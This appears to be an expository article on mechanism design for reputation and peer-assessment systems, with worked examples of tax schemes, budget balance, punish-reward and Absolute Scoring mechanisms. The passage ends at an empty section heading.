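# Taxes and Budget Balance in Reputation and Peer-Assessment Mechanisms

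## Reputation as a mechanism design problem

A reputation mechanism is a set of rules for turning participants' reports about themselves and one another into published scores. The participants may be people, firms or computer networks. An operator collects the reports, calculates the scores and keeps the accounts if money changes hands. The operator wants each score to match the participant's real quality, but those who know most about that quality often gain by misstating it. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the search for rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a good joint outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) reports that the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who gave the field its basic definition in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a "message center", and a pre-set rule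 assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) applied this framework to reputation in *Perceptions and Truth*, with two cases in mind. One is an online marketplace such as eBay or Amazon. Buyers judge a seller by whether the goods are authentic, how fast they arrive and how the seller handles complaints, and the site combines their feedback into a score, such as positive ratings minus negative ones. Buyers can honestly disagree because their experiences differ. Many leave no feedback, and those who do may lean towards praise. The seller can keep a record of every sale, but the usual rating systems don't use that information.

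The other case is a set of computer networks that rate one another's trustworthiness. Network administrators filter incoming traffic partly with block lists, which rate single machines. A handful of organisations compile these lists from evidence such as spam, scanning and password-guessing attacks. Naghizadeh Ardabili and Liu, in *Establishing Network Reputation via Mechanism Design*, argued that decisions based on particular machines lead to mostly reactive security policies, and looked for a way to rate whole networks. Each network already sees the traffic that others send it, so an authority that all of them accept could ask for their assessments and combine them. But networks may decline to take part, report falsely or collude, as Liu (2013) noted in the slides *Network Reputation*.

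### Quality, observations and reports

The model has $K \geq 2$ participants, $N_1$ to $N_K$. Participant $N_i$ has a true quality $r_{ii}$, a number from 0 to 1. The first subscript denotes the observer and the second the observed, so $r_{ii}$ is what $N_i$ knows about itself. The model treats this knowledge as exact and private. Naghizadeh and Liu concede that real participants may lack the resources to monitor themselves so closely.

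Others see $N_i$ only in part. $N_j$'s observation of $N_i$, written $R_{ji}$, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and variance $\sigma_{ji}^2$. If $\mu_{ji} = r_{ii}$, the observation is unbiased, meaning that it may be wrong on any one occasion but is right on average. The operator may also have an observation, $R_{0i}$, perhaps from randomly auditing a seller's transactions or monitoring the traffic that leaves a network. The normal distribution is convenient but slightly awkward, since it allows observations below 0 or above 1. A stronger assumption is that $N_i$ knows the distributions from which others' observations of it are drawn, though not the draws themselves. The observers need not know these distributions. The argument for this is that a seller who has followed its own dealings with a buyer can infer how they looked to the buyer.

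$N_i$ reports its own quality in its self-report $x_{ii}$ and $N_j$'s quality in its cross-report $x_{ij}$. Either report can be dishonest. A seller with a true quality of 0.5 can claim 0.9, and a buyer who observed 0.5 can report 0.2. Some mechanisms collect both kinds of report, and others collect only one.

The operator computes a reputation index for each participant from the reports and any observations of its own. An absolute index $\hat r_i^A$ estimates $r_{ii}$ independently of the other participants' qualities. A proportional index $\hat r_i^R$ estimates $N_i$'s share of the total quality, $r_{ii}/\sum_k r_{kk}$. For example, if three sellers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their correct absolute indices are the same numbers, and their correct proportional indices are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the third seller claims a quality of 1.0 and the operator believes it, the other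 two sellers' absolute indices do not change, but their proportional indices fall to 0.36 and 0.24. The third seller's proportional index rises to 0.40, above that of the seller with the highest true quality.

Which index is more useful depends on the decision. A buyer who avoids every seller below some standard needs absolute indices, because all the sellers on offer may fall short of it. Proportional indices amount to a ranking, and they make participants compete for a fixed total.

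### The centralised problem

The operator's aim is to make the total error of the indices as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_i \left|\hat r_i^A - r_{ii}\right| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min \sum_i \left|\hat r_i^R - \frac{r_{ii}}{\sum_k r_{kk}}\right|.$$

In the example, the third seller's false claim produces a total error of 0.5 in the absolute indices and 0.30 in the proportional ones. In the centralised solution, an operator who knows every true quality publishes it (or the corresponding share), and the error is zero.

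No operator has that knowledge, because each participant holds a piece of it. Economists call such a setting decentralised because the information is dispersed, even if a single company runs the whole system, as eBay does with its ratings. The same situation is common outside reputation. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) describes a manager who must divide limited resources among the users of a network but does not know what the resources are worth to each user, and so cannot calculate the best division directly.

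An environment $e$ contains everything the operator does not control, namely the participants' true qualities, their preferences and their number. The goal $\gamma(e)$ is the set of outcomes the operator wants in that environment, here those in which the indices equal the true qualities. The operator chooses a mechanism, which consists of a message space $\mathcal{M}$, the set of messages participants may send, and an outcome function $h$, which turns those messages into indices and, if the operator uses them, taxes. In a simple mechanism, each participant reports a number between 0 and 1 about itself, and $h$ returns that number as its index. In another, close to what many rating sites do, each participant sends cross-reports on all the others, and $h$ returns as $N_i$'s index the average of the cross-reports on $N_i$ and the operator's own observation. A mechanism implements the goal if,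 in every environment, the messages that self-interested participants choose lead to an outcome in $\gamma(e)$.

### What participants want

Everything now depends on preferences. Naghizadeh and Liu build them from two parts. With absolute indices, the truth part of $N_i$'s utility is

$$I_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} f_i\!\left(\left|\hat r_j^A - r_{jj}\right|\right).$$

For each other participant, participant $i$ incurs a loss $f_i(x)$, where $x$ is the gap between the published index and the true quality, and these losses are added up. The function is increasing and convex, so larger errors cause disproportionately larger losses. With $f_i(x) = x^2$, for example, an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1. This part reflects how participants use the scores. A buyer needs to know which sellers to trust, and a network operator needs to know whose traffic to filter.

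The image part is

$$II_i = g_i(\hat r_i^A),$$

where $g_i$ is increasing and concave. $N_i$ likes a high index for itself, though each further gain is worth no more than the one before. A seller with a better score attracts more customers, and a website whose network has a better score is easier to reach. For proportional indices, the same two formulas hold with $\hat r^R$ in place of $\hat r^A$ and shares in place of true qualities.

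The two parts combine as $u_i = \lambda I_i + (1-\lambda) II_i$, where the weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the participant is a truth type, such as an Amazon buyer, or a closed military network that must choose its outside connections carefully and does not care how outsiders rate it. At $\lambda = 0$ it is an image type, such as an Amazon seller or a phishing site in search of traffic. Participants in between are mixed types, such as an eBay seller who wants a good score and also wants to know which buyers will pay. The operator knows that participants like accuracy and a high score, but the exact shapes of $f_i$ and $g_i$ are private. This model does not cover vandals who report at random, since they may care about neither part.

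Money enters as a tax $t_i$, the net amount that $N_i$ pays. A negative tax is a payment received. The participant's overall utility is

$$v_i = u_i - t_i.$$

Economists call this form quasi-linear: money simply adds to or subtracts from the value of the outcome. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives two reasons for bringing money in. A plain ranking of outcomes shows that someone prefers one to another but not by how much, and money is a yardstick for the difference. It can also pass from one participant to another. (Nisan counts money received as positive, so the sign in that chapter is the reverse.)

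Suppose the third of the three sellers is an image type with $g_3(x) = x$. It gains 0.5 by falsely raising its absolute index from 0.5 to 1.0, while another seller, a truth type with $f_i(x) = x^2$, loses 0.25 from the same claim. Even if the third seller were a mixed type, the lie would not reduce its own truth part, because the sum in $I_i$ leaves out $N_i$'s own index. The operator therefore needs leverage, which is something it controls and participants care about, most commonly a tax. A tax that rises by more than 0.5 when the seller makes the false claim would remove the gain.

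### Predicting what participants report

$N_i$ must usually choose its message without knowing what the others know or will send. Write $m_i$ for its message and $m_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The message $m_i$ is a dominant strategy if

$$v_i(m_i, m_{-i}) \geq v_i(m_i', m_{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative } m_i' \text{ and every } m_{-i}.$$

A dominant strategy is the best choice, or tied for best, whatever the others do. The textbook example is bidding truthfully in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they cannot do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

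Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement. Participants share a belief about the probability of each combination of private information, and each participant's strategy maximises its expected utility given that belief and the others' strategies. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that honest cross-reports are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the averaging mechanism when observations are unbiased and participants care about accuracy. If everyone else is honest, a false report only pushes the average away from the truth. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because a participant who knew that another reviewer was adding 0.2 to its report would bring the average closer to the truth by subtracting 0.2 from its own.

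Parkes (2001), in the thesis chapter *Classic Mechanism Design*, ranks dominant strategies first because participants can choose them without making assumptions about one another. Plain Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually use, ranks last. It depends on participants knowing one another's preferences, and Parkes considers it close to useless in mechanism design when they don't. Garjani and colleagues do rely on Nash equilibrium, but they supply a step-by-step algorithm that lets participants find it from aggregate information alone.

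Participants must also be willing to join. A mechanism is individually rational if each participant expects to do at least as well by joining as by taking a fixed outside alternative. This condition has three versions, depending on when participants make the comparison. Parkes treats the interim version as the most natural. In it, a participant knows its own private information but has only expectations about the others'. The ex ante version applies when participants must commit before learning their own private information, and the ex post version applies when they can still withdraw after seeing the result.

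For a truth type that relies on its own observations, Naghizadeh and Liu set the payoff from staying out at $-\sum_{j\neq i} E[f_i(|R_{ij} - r_{jj}|)]$, the negative of its expected loss from judging everyone else unaided. But someone who stays out of a rating site can often still read the ratings. Voluntary participation requires that each participant prefer joining to staying out alone while everyone else joins, and it can fail where individual rationality holds.

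### Four kinds of budget balance

If the operator uses taxes, it collects a net total of $\sum_i t_i$. A positive sum is a surplus left over after all payouts, and a negative sum is a deficit that the operator must cover. The budget balances when the sum is zero, so that money only moves among participants. Authors disagree on when the sum has to be zero, and they often use the same name for different requirements.

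This example has three participants who, for simplicity, observe one another without error. Honest self-reports and cross-reports therefore always agree, and the reports can conflict only out of equilibrium. $N_3$'s quality is high or low with equal probability. Each cell lists the taxes of $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ in that order. The amounts are arbitrary and only illustrate the accounting.

| Kind of balance | Reports agree, $N_3$ high | Reports agree, $N_3$ low | Reports on $N_2$ conflict |
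|---|---|---|---|
| At every set of reports | 2, −1, −1 (sum 0) | −3, 1, 2 (sum 0) | −2, 4, −2 (sum 0) |
| Only at equilibrium | 2, −1, −1 (sum 0) | −3, 1, 2 (sum 0) | 0, 4, 0 (sum 4) |
| In expectation | 2, 1, 0 (sum 3) | −2, −1, 0 (sum −3) | 0, 4, 0 (sum 4) |
| Weak (no deficit) | 2, 0, −1 (sum 1) | 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 4, −1 (sum 3) |

Balance at every set of reports is the safest for the operator, whose accounts balance even if participants lie or make mistakes. Balance only at equilibrium protects the operator as long as everyone behaves as the theory predicts. In the second row, a conflict leaves the operator with 4, but this definition would also allow a loss of 4. Naghizadeh and Liu define budget balance as balance at equilibrium, as do Garjani and colleagues, although a particular mechanism may do better than the definition requires.

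*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) requires taxes to sum to zero for every combination of private information that participants might hold, a condition usually called ex post balance. This covers every set of reports the operator can receive if participants report exactly that information and the mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium. It does not cover every set when messages can contradict each other, as a self-report and a cross-report can.

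Balance in expectation, or ex ante balance, means only that payments sum to zero on average. The operator in the third row gains 3 half the time and loses 3 the other half. A large marketplace that runs the mechanism thousands of times may be able to absorb the losses, but a small association without reserves could fail after the first one.

Weak balance rules out deficits but permits surpluses. Pram and Schipper, who have public procurement in mind, care more about avoiding a deficit than a surplus, because cost overruns are the familiar problem there. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, call exact balance "strong" and describe the surplus under weak balance as burned money, because the traders pay it and neither receives it. In most of the settings they review, burning money is pure waste, but they prove that it can leave both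 buyer and seller much better off when the mechanism may be randomized and honesty must be a dominant strategy. Definitions in the older literature can be inconsistent. Parkes defines budget balance as a sum of exactly zero, but the chapter's formal definition of ex post balance requires only a non-negative sum, which is weak balance.

A weakly budget-balanced scheme can sometimes be turned into one that balances in expectation. The weak scheme in the table has an expected surplus of 0.5 when everyone is honest. If the operator pays out 0.5 regardless of the reports, reporting incentives stay the same and the budget balances in expectation. But the sums become 0.5 and −0.5, so the scheme no longer guarantees against a deficit. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same step for a market with one seller, where any money the operator expects to keep can go to the seller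 without making the buyers worse off.

Balancing the budget every time is harder than balancing it on average. *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints* (Börgers and Norman, 2005) proves that the two requirements are equivalent in Bayesian mechanism design if participants' private information is independent and they decide whether to join after learning their own. The independence condition does not fit reputation well, because what $N_i$ knows about itself and what $N_j$ has observed of $N_i$ both depend on the same quality, $r_{ii}$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the equivalence for a mechanism that uses both.

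## When a tax is needed and when something else will do

Suppose the operator publishes whatever participants claim about themselves, so that $\hat r_i^A = x_{ii}$, and charges nobody. An image type's utility is then $g_i(x_{ii})$, which rises with its own report, so it reports 1 regardless of its quality or what the others do. If every participant is an image type, every index is 1 and the scores are useless.

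A truth type is harder to predict because its report does not affect the indices it cares about. It gets the same payoff from reporting 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so honesty is a dominant strategy only in the sense that it ties with every lie. A mixed type that puts 99% of the weight on accuracy and 1% on its image still reports 1, because exaggerating improves its image without affecting the accuracy it cares about. A group of participants who all want accurate scores may therefore fail to produce them.

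### A price on harm

A false self-report harms the people who rely on it. Naghizadeh and Liu compare reputation indices to a public good, which everyone uses at once, like street lighting, and which individuals provide poorly without coordination. The usual remedy is to charge each person for the harm they do to others.

Suppose an image type with $g_1(x) = x$ overstates its quality by $e$, and two truth types with $f_i(x) = x^2$ read its index. Each reader loses $e^2$, so the total harm is $2e^2$. If the operator charges the image type exactly that amount, its net gain is $e - 2e^2$, which is largest at $e = 0.25$. The charge stops it from claiming a perfect score, but it still exaggerates, because up to that point a little more exaggeration benefits it more than it hurts the readers.

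That result would suit an operator who wanted to maximise total utility, but the operator here wants accurate indices. Naghizadeh and Liu make this point about mixed types with proportional indices. The standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves taxes align each participant's interests with the sum of everyone's utilities, which includes the pleasure participants take in their own high scores.

The operator could not calculate the harm anyway, because it knows neither the true quality nor the readers' loss functions. A workable tax therefore needs a proxy for the true quality. Absolute Scoring uses the operator's own observation, and peer prediction uses another participant's report.

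### Competing for shares

No tax is necessary if a false self-report already hurts the participant who makes it. With proportional indices, it can. In the Fair Ranking mechanism, each participant submits only a self-report, and the operator publishes

$$\hat r_i^R = \frac{x_{ii}}{\sum_k x_{kk}}.$$

The operator needs no taxes, cross-reports or observations of its own. If all participants are truth types, honesty is an equilibrium. To prove this, suppose everyone except $N_i$ is honest, and let $S$ be the sum of their qualities. The error in the index of another participant $N_j$ is

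$$\left|\frac{r_{jj}}{x_{ii}+S}-\frac{r_{jj}}{r_{ii}+S}\right| = \frac{r_{jj}\,|x_{ii}-r_{ii}|}{(x_{ii}+S)(r_{ii}+S)}.$$

This is zero when $x_{ii} = r_{ii}$ and positive otherwise, as long as $r_{jj}$ is positive. Since $f_i$ is increasing, any lie makes $N_i$ worse off.

For example, suppose the true qualities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the correct shares are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If $N_1$ reports 1.0, the reports total 2.2 instead of 2.0. $N_1$'s index rises to 0.455 and the other two fall to 0.273 each. $N_1$ then has a less accurate picture of $N_2$ and $N_3$, and as a truth type it gets nothing in return.

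Naghizadeh and Liu present this as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but their proof shows something slightly stronger. As long as the others report honestly, honesty is $N_i$'s best reply whatever their qualities are, so $N_i$'s beliefs about those qualities don't matter. If $N_2$ reported 0.9 instead of 0.6 and $N_1$ knew it, $N_1$ would do better to report 1.0 than 0.8 (with $f_1(x) = x^2$), because the larger total would partly correct $N_2$'s inflated share. There are other equilibria. For example, if everyone reports exactly half their quality, the shares are still correct and nobody gains by changing their report. This is harmless here, but it means the operator can't read absolute qualities from the reports.

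The mechanism fails with image types. In the example, $N_1$'s false report raises its own share by 0.055 and makes the other indices wrong, but an image type does not care about the other indices. Its share always rises with its report, so it reports 1. If all three participants do the same, each gets a third.

For mixed types, the outcome depends on how much they mind small errors. Suppose $f_1(x) = x$, $g_1(x) = x$ and the two parts of utility have equal weight. Shares always sum to one, so $N_1$'s gain of 0.055 equals the combined error in the other two indices, and $N_1$ is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Even a small charge for inaccuracy then makes honesty better. Naghizadeh and Liu give this as a case where the Absolute Scoring tax, combined with proportional indices, produces the correct shares. But with $f_1(x) = x^2$, the same false report lowers the accuracy part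 of $N_1$'s utility by only about 0.0015, so the mixed type exaggerates.

One way to deal with image types is to stop their reports from affecting their own shares. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, studied how a group can divide a sum of money when its members disagree about who deserves what. Each member reports only the relative claims of the others. With three participants, write $q^k_{ji}$ for $N_k$'s opinion of how many times $N_i$'s share $N_j$ deserves. $N_1$ then receives

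$$\frac{1}{1+q^2_{31}+q^3_{21}},$$

which contains nothing that $N_1$ reported. With the qualities above and honest, accurate reports, this is $1/(1+0.75+0.75) = 0.40$, the correct share. A member who cares only about its own share cannot gain by lying, though it does not gain by being honest either.

However, the shares may not add up to the whole dollar. If $N_2$ claims that $N_3$ deserves three times as much as $N_1$, then $N_1$'s share falls to 0.21 and $N_3$'s rises to 0.43, while $N_2$'s stays at 0.30. The total is 0.94, so 6% of the dollar goes to nobody. De Clippel and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with three participants, because their rule is the only one that prevents a report from affecting its sender's share and also adopts any division on which all the reports agree.

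Exact division becomes possible with four or more participants. The operator cuts the dollar into as many equal parts as there are participants and assigns each part a different residual claimant. It divides each part among the other participants, ignoring the claimant's report, and gives the claimant whatever is left. The claimant can't enlarge the remainder because its report doesn't affect how that part is divided.

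Carvalho and Larson (2013), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, also describe a strategy-proof, budget-balanced way to share a fixed reward, but they warn that participants may collude, for instance by agreeing to praise each other. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) applies the same separation to a contest with a fixed number of winners. The operator divides participants into clusters, and participants review only people outside their own cluster. The reviews determine how many winners each cluster gets and who they are, and a lottery rounds fractional places to whole ones.

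Competition can also limit exaggeration by someone who reports on several things of their own. The Isotonic Mechanism, designed for scientific conferences, has authors rank their own papers and then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit. An author can't use the ranking to praise every paper. If the reviewers' averages are 5 and 7 but the author ranks the lower-scoring paper first, the closest scores consistent with the ranking are 6 and 6. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that, for authors with two submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the adjustment reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17. For the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, it fell from 2.16 to 1.00. Only 24.3% of authors had more than one paper, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author.

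Those rankings had no consequences, so authors had little reason to manipulate them. ICML began to use the adjusted scores in its decisions in 2026. Su and colleagues accept that authors may have goals the theory leaves out. An author who wants as many acceptances as possible might rank a borderline paper above a very strong one that will get in anyway, to raise the borderline paper's score. A senior researcher might favour the papers of students who are about to graduate.

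### Rewarding a self-report that peers support

A participant with a single absolute index faces no such trade-off. The averaging mechanism avoids the problem by ignoring self-reports and publishing only the peer average $\bar x_{0i}$, but that throws away what $N_i$ knows. The punish-reward mechanism of Naghizadeh Ardabili and Liu uses the self-report if it is close to this average and penalises $N_i$ if it is not:

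$$\hat r_i^A = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\bar x_{0i}+x_{ii}}{2} & \text{if } |x_{ii}-\bar x_{0i}| \le \epsilon,\\[6pt] \bar x_{0i}-|x_{ii}-\bar x_{0i}| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the peer average is 0.70 and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.20, a self-report of 0.80 produces an index of 0.75, while a self-report of 0.95 produces one of 0.45. The incentive comes from the index, and the operator neither pays nor charges anyone, so the budget balances trivially.

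The operator sets the tolerance $\epsilon = a\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation of the peer average and $a$ is a number the operator chooses. $N_i$ must report before it sees the average, but it knows the average's distribution. With $g_i(x) = x$, its best self-report is $r_{ii} + a\sigma' y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $a$, so $N_i$ exaggerates by less than the tolerance.

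The following figures come from applying the formulas to ten networks. One network has a true quality of 0.75, and its nine peers' observations of it are unbiased with a variance of 0.1. The operator has no observation of its own.

| Rule | Self-report | Expected index | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | not used | 0.750 | 0.084 |
| Punish-reward, $a = 1.7$ | 0.788 | 0.736 | 0.073 |
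| Punish-reward, $a = 2$ | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.075 |
| Punish-reward, $a = 2.5$ | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.084 |

The error is lowest near $a = 1.7$, about 13% below simple averaging, and this best value of $a$ is the same for any true quality and any $\sigma'$. But the network's expected index is then lower than under averaging alone, because random variation in the peer average triggers the penalty too often, so the network would prefer not to send a self-report. The network gains by reporting when $a$ is about 2 or higher, and the operator's error stays below that of averaging up to about $a = 2.5$. Both therefore gain in this range, and the operator keeps most of the improvement near $a = 2$.

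An exaggerated self-report improves accuracy because the exaggeration is predictable and the report contains no random noise, while the peer average is noisy. In this model the operator could calculate the exaggeration, subtract it and recover the true quality exactly, but a network that expected the subtraction would exaggerate more. The mechanism therefore depends on the operator committing to use the self-report less than it could.

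It also depends on honest cross-reports and on everyone knowing $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a single observation. Naghizadeh Ardabili and Liu argue that peers will be honest because their cross-reports don't affect their own indices and they don't know the true quality well enough to manipulate the result. Their own calculations cast doubt on this. When the observed network is unaware of any bias, a small upward bias in the cross-reports reduces the index's error because it triggers the penalty less often. A peer that wants an accurate index therefore has a reason to add a little to what it observed. If the network knows about the bias and adapts to it, the error is lowest when the peer subtracts half the amount by which the network would exaggerate. The analysis does not establish where these mutual adjustments would end.

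### The impossibility result for mixed types

Naghizadeh and Liu settle for a punish-reward mechanism because they conclude that mixed types make perfectly accurate absolute indices unattainable. In *Navigating Internet Neighborhoods*, Liu (2013) states without qualification that the centralised solution cannot be implemented in Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The argument begins with the revelation principle. Whatever participants do in a complicated mechanism, the operator could instead ask for their private information and carry out their strategies for them. So if any mechanism produces the correct indices in equilibrium, honesty must also be an equilibrium when the operator asks directly. For every participant and every false claim $e_i'$ about its private information $e_i$, this requires

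$$E\left[u_i(\gamma(e_i,e_{-i}))\mid e_i\right] \;\geq\; E\left[u_i(\gamma(e_i',e_{-i}))\mid e_i\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ assigns each participant an index equal to its reported quality. Suppose $N_i$ has quality $r$ and claims a higher quality $r'$. Its index rises from $r$ to $r'$, and the others' stay the same. The truth part of its utility is unchanged and the image part increases, so the condition fails.

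This reasoning is valid for any mechanism whose only outcome is a set of indices. But the condition contains $u_i$, the utility before tax, and not $v_i = u_i - t_i$. Let $T_i(r' \mid r)$ be the expected tax on a participant with quality $r$ that reports $r'$. With taxes, and leaving out the weight $\lambda$, honesty requires

$$T_i(r' \mid r) - T_i(r \mid r) \;\geq\; g_i(r') - g_i(r).$$

For a tax to secure honesty, a false claim must raise the expected tax by at least as much as it raises the participant's image utility. The proof does not rule out such a tax. Naghizadeh and Liu include a tax term when they discuss mixed types with proportional indices, and conclude that suitable taxes can secure honesty. Part of the contrast they draw between the two kinds of index therefore comes from allowing a tax in only one of them.

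Whether a suitable tax exists depends on what the operator knows about $g_i$. If the operator knows $g_i$ exactly, it can charge $g_i(x_{ii})$, which cancels the benefit of a higher index, and add a charge for inaccuracy to make honesty strictly better than lying.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proves that when an expert has a stake in a decision, every payment rule under which honesty is optimal is a proper scoring rule minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary scoring rule, which pays according to how well the forecast matches the weather, leaves the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can remove that reason by subtracting the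 forecaster's gain from the payment. In a reputation mechanism, the published index corresponds to the decision, and an unbiased observation of quality corresponds to the weather.

However, $g_i$ is private. Boutilier finds that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's stake cannot generally guarantee honesty but can limit how much the expert misreports. If the decision maker knows each possible stake to within $\delta$, the expert's report differs from its belief by at most $\sqrt{4\delta/m}$, where $m$ measures how steeply the payment falls for wrong forecasts. With $\delta = 0.02$, the limit is 0.2 when $m = 2$ and 0.1 when $m = 8$.

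The same thing happens with reputation when the operator can't tell how much each seller gains from a higher index. Suppose one seller gains 1 per unit of index and another gains 2. The operator charges both 1.5 per unit, plus $c$ times the squared gap between the seller's self-report and an unbiased observation of its quality. The seller that gains 1 understates its quality by $0.25/c$, and the other overstates its quality by the same amount. A larger $c$ shrinks both errors but never removes them. If quality comes in steps of 0.1, however, any $c$ above 5 makes both sellers report honestly, because even the smallest possible lie costs more than it earns.

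The published proof rules out perfect accuracy when the operator can influence participants only through the indices. Taxes can reduce the error to nearly zero, and in some cases to exactly zero, but they must also use evidence from outside the self-report. A tax based on the self-report alone would have to match $g_i$ up to a constant, which would leave the participant indifferent between honesty and lying.

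### Monitoring, access and future dealings

An operator with its own observations can use them without charging anyone. The punish-reward mechanism still works if the operator replaces the peer average with a single observation of its own. It is then less precise, but a clique can no longer praise its members or slander outsiders. Naghizadeh and Liu consider independent observation indispensable when many participants are image types, because few valid cross-reports are then available.

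Monitoring works only if it can lead to a penalty. Naghizadeh and Liu mention a design for wireless networks in which a device estimates each user's transmission power. If a user exceeds its agreed level, the device transmits too, causing interference that cancels the benefit. In another design, the operator adjusts each user's download rate so that selfish users end up with the best overall division of upload capacity. System designers usually prefer such arrangements to taxes because they require no payments, though it is harder to find a suitable way to influence users. These arrangements can also waste resources, since interference destroys capacity, whereas a tax transfers money between participants.

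The operator can also choose whom to ask, or conceal how it will use the answers. Boutilier recommends experts whose interests are close to the decision maker's or whose stake is small, because these experts need little compensation. Concealing the decision rule weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, since the expert can't be sure which report will produce the decision they want. Naghizadeh and Liu note that Amazon's reviewer rankings and Google's PageRank rely partly on secrecy. They prefer open rules, which participants can understand before deciding whether to join.

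All these methods mainly discipline what participants say about themselves. When participants rate others, they often have no stake in the rating. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where "requesters" pay workers for small online tasks, workers' acceptance rates are often above 97% regardless of the quality of their work. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019) presents a rating system in which raters' scores affect them later. Workers whom a requester rates highly get early access to that requester's next tasks, and those rated poorly get access last. A requester who is too generous to a poor worker is therefore likely to get that worker again. Likewise, a worker's ratings of requesters determine the order in which the worker sees tasks.

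Gaikwad and colleagues tested this with 35 requesters, some using Boomerang and the others using ordinary ratings. Each requester then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times. The earlier ratings predicted an average of 4.6 of the ten choices with Boomerang and 3.9 without. Random guessing would predict 3.3, so the ordinary ratings contained very little information and Boomerang's somewhat more. Boomerang also reduced the average number of top ratings from 15.2 to 8.7 out of 21. In a similar test with 42 workers, the ratings predicted 5.6 choices with Boomerang and 4.5 without.

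Another part of the system shows each worker how often a requester rejects work from workers with similar ratings. Accepting everything may attract careless workers, and rejecting too much drives good workers away. Among 12 requesters, those who knew that workers would see these rates correctly accepted or rejected work 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others.

These were small, short experiments, and the future dealings were partly artificial. The requesters' later tasks drew on work the researchers had collected in advance, and the workers never had to complete the second round of tasks they had been told to expect. Gaikwad and colleagues do not prove that honesty is an equilibrium. The incentive also depends on repeat business, because a buyer who never expects to deal with a seller again loses nothing by leaving an inflated rating.

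## Taxing reports against the operator's own observation

An operator that observes participants itself can penalise a false self-report straight away, whether or not the parties will ever deal with each other again. In the Absolute Scoring mechanism of Naghizadeh and Liu, each participant submits only a self-report, and the operator publishes it as the participant's index, so $\hat r_i^A = x_{ii}$. The operator then compares the report with its own observation $R_{0i}$ and collects the tax

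$$t_i = \underbrace{(x_{ii}-R_{0i})^2}_{\text{charge}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(x_{jj}-R_{0j})^2}_{\text{rebate}}.$$

The charge is the squared difference between the report and the observation. The rebate is the average of the other participants' charges. $N_i$ must report before it learns $R_{0i}$, because otherwise it could copy the observation and owe no charge.

Suppose three sellers have true qualities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the operator observes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7.

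| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge if all are honest | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Rebate if all are honest | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Tax if all are honest | 0.005 | −0.010 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Tax if seller 1 reports 1.0 | 0.085 | −0.050 | −0.035 | 0 |

Seller 1 pays 0.005 even when it tells the truth, because the observation happened to be 0.1 too low. If it claims 1.0 instead, its charge rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and the other two sellers share the extra 0.08 equally. Seller 1 would have done best to report 0.7, but it could not have known that in advance.

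### Why honesty is best and the budget balances

A truth type's own index does not enter its utility, and its rebate depends only on other participants' reports. Its report therefore affects its payoff only through the charge. If the observation is unbiased with variance $\sigma_{0i}^2$, the expected charge is

$$E\left[(x_{ii}-R_{0i})^2\right] = (x_{ii}-r_{ii})^2 + \sigma_{0i}^2.$$

The operator's observation is $r_{ii}$ plus an error that averages zero. The expected squared gap between the report and the observation is therefore the squared difference between the report and $r_{ii}$, plus the variance of the error, because the cross term averages zero. $N_i$ cannot affect the variance, so it minimises its expected charge by reporting $r_{ii}$. Since the calculation doesn't involve anyone else's report, honesty is a dominant strategy.

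A lie of 0.2 now costs a truth type 0.04 on average. Any positive charge of this form would break the tie between honesty and lying. Naghizadeh and Liu describe the tax as a payment for the harm that inaccurate reports do to others, but the amounts can differ. If each of the other $K-1$ participants loses the square of the error, the total harm is $K-1$ times the increase in the charge. The difference doesn't matter for truth types, who gain nothing from lying even without the tax.

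The budget balances because the operator returns each charge to the other $K-1$ participants in equal parts:

$$\sum_i t_i = \sum_i (x_{ii}-R_{0i})^2 - \frac{K-1}{K-1}\sum_j (x_{jj}-R_{0j})^2 = 0.$$

This holds for every set of reports, however poor the observations are, which is more than Naghizadeh and Liu's definition of balance requires. The money doesn't have to be split equally. When it is, a participant pays if its charge is above the average of all the charges and receives money if it is below.

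### How a noisy observation elicits an exact answer

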